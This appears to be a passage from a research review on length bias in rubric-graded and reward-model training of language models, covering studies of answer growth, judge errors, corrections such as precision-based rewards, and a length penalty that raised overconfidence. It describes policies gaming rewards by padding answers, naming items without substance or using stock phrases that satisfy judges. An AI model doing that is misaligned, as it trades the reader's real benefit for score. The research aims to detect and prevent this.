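| Correlation with length, within a prompt | +0.525 | −0.005 |

The largest gain was on criteria requiring safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a professional. The share of these criteria satisfied rose from 25.6% to 60.4%.

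Mahmoud and colleagues caution that these correlations do not establish a cause. They calculated the within-prompt correlation by comparing answers to the same question from eight stages of training. Length and coverage both rose during training, and two quantities that rise together will correlate even if neither affects the other. GRPO can also change the length of answers by itself.

The judge's mistakes probably don't explain most of the growth, because the judge in this run agreed with a panel of three stronger models on 92% of criteria. But judging errors can increase the growth. With a weaker judge, which often gave credit that the panel rejected, answers grew to 4.1 times their original length instead of 2.8 times.

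### Were the longer answers better?

The panel of three models preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of the medical prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answer on 78.4% when it did not. It rated the trained model's answers higher for completeness (5.63 against 4.56 out of 7) but lower for factual correctness (4.00 against 4.85) and much lower for conciseness (2.80 against 5.71).

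However, the judges without a rubric were not neutral about length, because their instructions told them to rate conciseness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. The fall in factual correctness is harder to dismiss, because answers that covered more of the rubric's "present" criteria also tended to contain more false claims. The share of claims that were false was not higher, and the extra errors came mainly from making more claims.

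*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar reversal for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. After rubric training, its medical answers were four times as long, and two judges that were not given a rubric preferred the original model in 66% and 94% of comparisons. But for creative and practical writing, both judges almost always preferred the trained model.

### Exam answers with a fixed number of points

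*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) found no overall advantage for longer answers in exam grading. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. The same six configurations then graded all the answers, using the official answer and marking criteria wherever the exam boards had published them.

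Within a question, longer answers tended to score higher, with a median rank correlation of +0.60 to +0.74 depending on the judge. But Sonnet's answers averaged about 520 characters and scored only slightly higher than Luna's, which averaged about 230 (0.875 of full marks versus 0.868). Scores differed most among Luna's own answers, rising from 0.790 at low effort to 0.934 at high effort with almost no change in length.

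According to Lin, the judges give marks for the criteria an answer covers. More complete answers to the same question are often longer, so length correlates with score, but a wordier style that covers the same criteria earns no extra marks.

This is plausible, but the comparison rests on two model families. If Sonnet's answers were slightly worse in content, a small preference for length could have offset this. The length correlation may also be inflated if it includes the empty answer sheet that Lin had the judges grade to check the bottom of the scale. Lin doesn't say whether it does. On a question where every other answer earned full marks, the empty sheet alone would produce a rank correlation of about 0.6.

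Lin's result is compatible with the growth that Mahmoud and colleagues observed. The exam rubrics have at most four criteria, so a competent short answer can cover them all. With 26 criteria, there is more to gain from a longer answer. The exam writers also had no training on the rubrics, so they had not learned which additions earn marks.

### Asking the same model for more detail

In a clinical benchmark from November 2026, short answers left many criteria unmet. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max to interpret 406 clinical cases, once each with a concise, a standard and a detailed prompt. DeepSeek's median answer grew from about 500 characters with the concise prompt to 1,900 with the detailed one, and Qwen's from about 820 to 2,500.

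Scores rose with length for both models, by an average of 0.058 per 1,000 characters on a scale from 0 to 1. The text was in Chinese, where 1,000 characters contain much more information than in English. The benchmark also gives a zero to any answer with a listed safety-critical error, but such errors were rare, so this penalty did little to offset the points gained by adding detail.

Zhao and colleagues point out that the prompts changed the content of the answers as well as their length. Physicians wrote the criteria and weighted them by clinical importance, so some of the gain probably reflected better answers. Adjusting for length had little effect on the rankings. The order of ten models stayed the same on cases built from real laboratory reports. On the standardized cases, Kimi-K3 moved into second place, ahead of Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro.

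### Rubric training that shortened answers

In *Health-SCORE*, Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026) condensed HealthBench's physician-written criteria into 29 reusable ones. For each prompt, a language model selects the relevant criteria, about 11 or 12 on average. One of the 29 is that an answer should not be long, redundant or overly detailed.

| Reward used in training | Average final answer |
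|---|---|
| None (original model) | 683 tokens |
| Five fixed, general criteria | 601 tokens |
| Physicians' criteria for each prompt | 425 tokens |
| Health-SCORE | 364 tokens |

The criterion against long answers cannot explain the whole effect, because training on the physicians' own criteria shortened answers almost as much. The tasks probably contributed, since many involve working with information the user supplied, and additions are often errors. In one example, the model had to turn a parent's description of a child's ear infection into a structured medical note. The original model invented findings from a physical examination, while the trained model kept to the supplied facts and wrote a much shorter note.

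Yang and colleagues also placed the criteria in the model's prompt during training. The model may have written less partly because it was following an instruction to be brief, which it would not see if the rubric were hidden. They warn that a model that writes short answers may still use other shortcuts, such as stock phrases that satisfy the judge.

### Which changes to the reward control length?

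In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train the same Qwen2.5 model on RubricHub's medical questions with several different rewards. They measured win rates with a judge that did not use the rubric and compared each trained policy with the original model.

| Reward | Average length in characters | Rubric coverage | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 2,432 | 22.6% | – |
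| Usual rubric reward | 9,195 | 35.7% | 3.1% |
| Two criteria added, for necessity and correctness | 8,457 | 37.6% | 4.3% |
| More weight on criteria about what to avoid | 9,106 | 36.4% | 8.5% |
| Coverage combined with precision | 3,533 | 32.5% | 68.0% |

Telling the judge to check that every part of an answer is necessary barely shortened the answers. One criterion added to about 26 others has little effect on the score, whereas Health-SCORE's criterion against long answers is one of about 11 or 12 when the selector includes it. An answer that already fails the criterion also gets no further penalty under that criterion for being longer.

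The last reward measures unnecessary text sentence by sentence. Rubric coverage is a form of recall, like ROUGE's, so Ryu and colleagues combine it with precision in an F1 score. Precision is the share of sentences that are both correct and necessary. Each criterion is worth one unit of credit, which is split equally among the sentences that address it. A sentence counts as necessary if its total credit reaches a threshold that the judge sets. Unneeded or repetitive sentences therefore lower the reward even when they are correct.

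This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because only the reward changed between runs. It shows that the reward can largely control length, but it does not prove that the usual reward caused all the growth, since a penalty on unneeded sentences would also limit any growth caused by GRPO. The win rates come from the same judge prompt that Mahmoud and colleagues used, which favors conciseness, but under a different prompt the precision-based policy won even more comparisons (84.8%).

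Another option, proposed in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, is to group criteria and give credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it and avoids a listed failure, such as delaying urgent care. An answer then can't make up for a missing emergency referral by collecting easy points within the same group. Scores on physician-written criteria not used in training were 36.8 with grouping and 26.0 with the usual reward, though the untrained model scored 54.1. Grouping did much less to limit length. Answers still averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 before training, because covering more groups still earned more credit.

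A direct limit on length has the opposite weakness. In the same paper, halving the maximum length made answers 42% shorter but barely changed their score on the physicians' criteria (27.1). Still, *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) reports that answer length stayed stable with an explicit length penalty and grew without bound otherwise.

### How a designer could tell in advance

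A rubric is most likely to reward length when it has many separate criteria, most of which give credit for including something and few of which penalize unneeded sentences. Comparing the total weights of these two kinds of criteria gives an early warning, but it does not reliably predict the effect, which also depends on the task and on how strictly the judge applies the criteria.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports a more direct test, which edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the usual rubric reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. Paraphrasing an answer without changing its meaning moved the reward by about one point, so the effect of deleting the key advice was no larger than noise.

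Adding correct, relevant material that no criterion required raised the reward by 22.7 points in medicine and by 10.8 in science. A judge that applied the criteria strictly would give such material no credit, so this edit tests the judge as well as the rubric. In science, adding substance raised the reward but merely naming an item did not, so a designer who tested only the effect of naming items would have missed the reward for longer answers.

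An easier check of the same kind is to prompt one model for concise answers and for detailed ones, as Zhao and colleagues did. If the detailed answers score higher, people who have not seen the rubric can compare the two sets and judge whether the added detail was worth reading.

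## When is preferring the longer answer a mistake?

A scorer makes a mistake when it prefers an answer because of extra words that don't help the reader. Few researchers would dispute this. Researchers do disagree about ordinary answers, where extra words usually add content, and about how much of the link between length and score a correction should remove.

### Two views of length

On one view, length is a spurious cue that accompanies quality in the training data but isn't part of it. Wang and colleagues therefore require a good reward model to give the same score to two versions of an answer that differ only in length. Words without content waste readers' time, and rewarding them trains policies to pad. Annotators' preference for a longer answer is weak evidence that it is better, because they can be wrong. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) notes that longer answers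 are more likely to contain inaccuracies, which annotators may miss on difficult tasks.

On the other view, longer answers are often longer because they contain more of what people want. An answer that lists three side effects of a drug is longer than one that lists only one, and a patient has good reason to prefer it. A scorer that ignored everything associated with length would also ignore the two additional side effects. Trained essay readers also gave longer essays higher grades, and at least part of that preference seems to have been justified. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* that how much length should count depends on the question. They suggest that a request beginning "Explain to me like I'm five" calls for a fuller answer than a question about what makes garlic spicy.

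### Desirability and information mass

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, try to separate what length contributes from everything else. They propose that a judge's view of an answer's quality is roughly a sum:

quality ∝ desirability + information mass

Desirability covers traits such as correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language, and does not depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which tends to grow with length. It is estimated by conditional entropy, which measures how much information the answer contains beyond what the question already determines.

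To test the first term, they had GPT-4 Turbo answer AlpacaEval's 805 instructions under various prompts, then judge each answer against its ordinary one. Pasting the same answer three times tripled its length without adding information, and its win rate fell below 50%. Answers that were biased, illogical, toxic or full of unrelated details also lost more often than they won, although they had about the same information mass as ordinary answers. Prompts that asked for relevance or sound logic raised the win rate.

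They tested the second term by asking for concise or detailed answers. Twenty-five people who work with language models also compared these answers with GPT-4 Turbo's ordinary ones. The table gives the win rates.

| Model that wrote the answers | Concise, people | Concise, judge | Detailed, people | Detailed, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 10.8% | 16.0% | 61.6% | 65.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 5.7% | 11.1% | 46.1% | 50.8% |
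| Qwen1.5 72B | 9.2% | 13.2% | 45.5% | 42.7% |

The three models' win rates were higher for detailed answers than for concise ones, by 51, 40 and 36 points with people as raters and by 50, 40 and 30 points with the judge. The judge therefore responded to added detail no more strongly than people did, although most judges favor length more than people do on natural answers. The participants may have been unusually patient readers, and they may share the judge's bias, but the result suggests that the preference for detail is not unique to automatic judges.

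Hu and colleagues then replaced AlpacaEval's fixed reference answers with ones of similar length to the answer under test, written to fit one of five word-count ranges. People now preferred GPT-4 Turbo's detailed answers 56.0% of the time, so about half of their lead remained. These votes are the right comparison for AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate, which also estimates a result at equal length. That win rate was 35.2% for GPT-4 Turbo's concise answers, while people preferred them 29.6% of the time. For the other two models' concise answers, it was about 20 points above the human rate, which suggests that the adjustment can raise the scores of short answers too much. The length-matched references are also imperfect, because writing to a word limit can change an answer's quality.

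Longer answers raised the win rate only up to a point. When GPT-4 Turbo wrote to each of the five length ranges, its win rate against its ordinary answers rose from 20.7% at an average of 146 words to 71.2% at 708, then fell to 67.0% at 913. Information mass was still rising, so Hu and colleagues attribute the fall to lower desirability, such as less consistency. The weakness in this theory is that they do not measure desirability separately, so it can be used to explain any result that information mass fails to predict. More varied text also has higher entropy, whether or not the reader wants it. The experiments show that judges respond to more than word count, but they don't establish that quality is the sum of desirability and information mass.

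### Length as a cause and as a by-product

*Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2026) describes the problem with a causal diagram. The prompt influences an answer's content and length, which can also influence each other. Content and length together produce the text that the reward model scores. Length and score can therefore be linked in two ways. Length may affect the score directly, so that the same content scores higher when it takes more words, or good content may both raise the score and take more words, so that the extra length is a by-product.

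Suppose a scorer gives one point for each correct, relevant fact and ignores everything else, and each fact takes 20 words. Answers with two, four and six facts then have 40, 80 and 120 words and score 2, 4 and 6, so length and score are perfectly correlated. But padding the first answer to 120 words leaves its score at 2, so the scorer meets the requirement that length alone should not affect the score.

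A correction that aims for zero correlation between score and length would make this scorer worse. Wang and colleagues say that pairs differing only in length are very hard to obtain, so they train reward models to give similar distributions of scores to answers of every length. They argue that any reward model unaffected by length must meet this condition, but that is true only if content does not influence length. In the example, the condition would require six-fact answers to score no higher on average than two-fact answers.

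Scores alone often cannot show whether a judge is responding to length itself or to something that longer responses contain more of. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user) in Google's Gemini models, found that LLM judges gave longer responses higher sycophancy ratings. The correlation was 0.18 overall and 0.55 for prompts that invoked authority. The judges may have been influenced by length itself, or the longer responses may have contained more flattery, because praise adds words. In one category the correlation was −0.16 because the most sycophantic responses were short and effusive, so length was not the only influence on the ratings, though it may have been one. *The Granularity Gap* concludes that only an experiment that holds length fixed could settle the question.

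### Keeping the content while changing the length

Asking a model for a shorter answer also changes the answer's content. The extended version of *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2025) gives the example of adding "Answer in 5 words" to the question "What is an apple?"

Kim and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite existing answers without changing their meaning. It added or removed filler and duplicate sentences, replaced redundant phrases, or changed the format. When a reward model preferred a long answer to a short one, they checked whether it still did after a rewrite changed the length of one of them. They counted a pair as biased if more than half of its rewrites reversed the preference.

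They applied this test to 49,861 pairs in which the labeled winner was the longer answer, and found bias in 47.4% of them. This percentage is uncertain because almost any rewrite can reverse the order of two answers with nearly equal scores, and the test has no comparison with rewrites that leave length unchanged. The double rewrite that Reber and colleagues used would help with this. A classifier that checked whether the rewrites kept the original meaning accepted more than 99% of them, so either the rewrites were very faithful or the check was lenient.

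The researchers then trained reward models on the reversed pairs and on pairs of answers with the same length but different content. When people preferred a much shorter answer, one model agreed with them only 24.9% of the time before this training and 49.3% after, which is close to chance. Its average accuracy on RewardBench was also close to chance, at 48.6% before and 50.6% after. The model's preference for length had weakened, but these results can't establish that it kept its ability to recognize quality, since it had little to lose.

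The policies provide better evidence. A policy trained with the original reward model won 28.5% of its comparisons with Llama 2 7B. One trained with the corrected model won 32.6%, with answers 45% shorter. So the original model had been rewarding a good deal of text that the judge did not value. ODIN, an earlier correction that learns separate scores for length and quality and discards the length score, produced similarly short answers but won only 11.3%. Kim and colleagues had to rebuild ODIN on a smaller model, so this result may understate its performance. Still, the comparison shows that two corrections can shorten answers by about the same amount but have very different effects on quality.

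### What a correction costs in accuracy

Bu and colleagues measured the drawbacks of two length-bias corrections, ODIN and the length balancing that Singhal and colleagues had used. They tested both on WebGPT's human labels, with reward models built on the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna. They then proposed a correction that adapts to the prompt.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Correlation with length | Errors where people chose the longer answer | Errors where people chose the shorter answer |
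|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 62.2% | 0.51 | 19.5% | 64.2% |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | −0.11 | 44.3% | 37.2% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | −0.07 | 45.1% | 39.1% |
| Adaptive correction | 63.2% | −0.02 | 30.5% | 46.6% |

The two older corrections nearly eliminated the correlation, but they turned a 45-point accuracy gap in favor of long answers into a gap of 6 or 7 points in favor of short ones.

Bu and colleagues call a question length-sensitive if people chose the longer answer, and they conclude that the older methods overcorrect. However, they did not examine whether these questions called for detail. A question would also count as length-sensitive if the annotator had fallen for padding. The lower accuracy shows only that length had helped predict the labels, which both sides accept. The longer answers may not have been better, so this result alone is not enough to settle which view is right.

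The loss of accuracy from balancing also depended on the data. When the same reward models were tested on Anthropic's dialogues, balancing had halved the correlation with length, from 0.66 to 0.32, and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. On Stack, it lowered accuracy by 6.5 points. Evidently, the models could rely much less on length and still judge the dialogues about as accurately, but they couldn't do the same for the technical questions.

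The adaptive correction also learns separate scores for quality and length, but it keeps both:

reward = quality score + weight(prompt) × length score

The model learns to weight length according to the prompt. This raised accuracy above the uncorrected model's in two of five combinations of dataset and base model, and lowered it in the other three. Results from PPO training were more favorable. GPT-4o preferred the adaptive policy's answers to the uncorrected policy's in 37% of comparisons and the reverse in 28%, although the adaptive policy's answers were 13% shorter. The policy trained with balanced data wrote answers less than half as long as the uncorrected policy's, and lost to it by 45% to 25%. A judge's bias toward longer answers could explain some of that loss, but not the adaptive policy's win.

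### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

A correction that weakens one bias can also strengthen another, and the harm can go unnoticed if nobody measures the second bias. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues demonstrated this in *Reward Bias Substitution*, which is their name for the effect. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO, using a Skywork reward model and prompts from UltraFeedback. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens in an answer, and ran each setting four times with different random seeds.

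They then tested the policies on 1,000 questions each from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and TriviaQA, which requires the model to write its own answer. On TriviaQA, the model also had to state how likely its answer was to be right.

| | Before training | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
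| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |

The strongest penalty shortened answers as intended and left the MMLU score unchanged, but the policy answered far fewer trivia questions correctly while stating higher confidence. Its confidence also became less predictive of whether it was right. Training without a penalty had none of these effects, so the penalty must have caused them. Results varied across the four runs, with a 95% interval of 29% to 52% for the lowest TriviaQA score. At the weaker penalty, the changes were too small to be sure of.

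The researchers suggest that the penalty discouraged hedging. Cautious phrases add words, and reward models tend to score confident answers higher. This is plausible, but they did not test whether the policy earned more reward by sounding confident. Stated confidence rose by only 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, so most of the overconfidence came from the additional mistakes, which the hedging explanation doesn't account for.

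The run also corrected a bias that was already small. The Skywork model's scores correlate only weakly with length among answers to the same prompt, and like other newer reward models, it can penalize verbosity. Without a length penalty, answers grew by just 6% during training. With the strongest penalty, they ended up shorter than before training. The experiment therefore gives reason not to add a penalty by default, but less reason to avoid one when a reward model strongly favors length.

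### Why scores on a fixed test set cannot reveal the problem

Developers usually check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed from such a set can reliably distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if developers know the true quality of every test answer.

The proof keeps the reward model, the correction and the test set the same and changes only the model from which training starts, so every test score stays the same. The researchers construct four starting models that lead to different outcomes. With the first, the correction improves the policy. With the second, the policy improves but a different bias grows. With the third, a different bias grows and the policy gets no better. With the fourth, the policy gets worse and no other bias grows. One therefore cannot tell from the test scores which outcome will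 occur.

The starting model matters because traits go together in its answers. Suppose a reward model pays w points per unit of length, and a correction removes that payment. In the simple case that the proof uses, where traits follow bell curves, the average confidence of the ideal policy changes by

−w × (covariance of length and confidence in the starting model's answers) / λ

Here λ is the weight of the KL penalty. If the starting model's longer answers are usually less confident, the covariance between length and confidence is negative, and the correction makes the policy more confident. If longer answers are usually more confident, the correction makes the policy less confident, and if length and confidence are unrelated, it leaves confidence unchanged. A test set of answers from other models can't be used to estimate this covariance.

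The researchers found a similar mismatch in practice when they applied the correction from *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* to five reward models and had each choose the best of 64 answers to a prompt. The average size of the correlation between length and score fell from 0.316 to 0.037 when all AlpacaEval prompts were pooled, but rose from 0.103 to 0.116 among answers to the same prompt. On grade-school math problems, the accuracy of the answers chosen by one of the five models fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

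The remedy is to train a policy with the corrected reward, or at least use the reward to select answers, and then measure both the real quality of the resulting answers and traits that developers did not intend to change. Lamparth and colleagues prove that this is enough to tell the four outcomes apart if the measurements include the trait that changed. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed comes with all the required results.

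A length penalty could favor sycophantic responses. When eight models responded to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, the responses that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter than those that did not. However, sycophancy did not change significantly in the GRPO runs.

### A test for a single preference

These results suggest a test for any pair in which a scorer prefers the longer answer. A developer can shorten that answer to the length of the other one, keeping everything the reader could use, and score it again. If the scorer now prefers the other answer across several such rewrites, its original preference was a mistake because it rewarded the extra words.

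If the preference survives, the scorer is responding to content. People who can check the claims and know what the reader needs should decide whether that content makes the answer better. If it does, the preference is correct and reversing it would be an error. If the extra content is false or unwanted, the scorer is wrong, but a length penalty is a poor remedy because it would also lower the scores of answers whose extra content is useful.

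The test does not work when length is part of what the reader wants. Suppose a parent asks for a bedtime story and a scorer prefers a ten-minute story over a three-minute one. Cutting the longer story to three minutes would make it less suitable for a parent who wanted ten. Whether the scorer chose correctly depends on how long the parent wanted to read, which the parent didn't specify.
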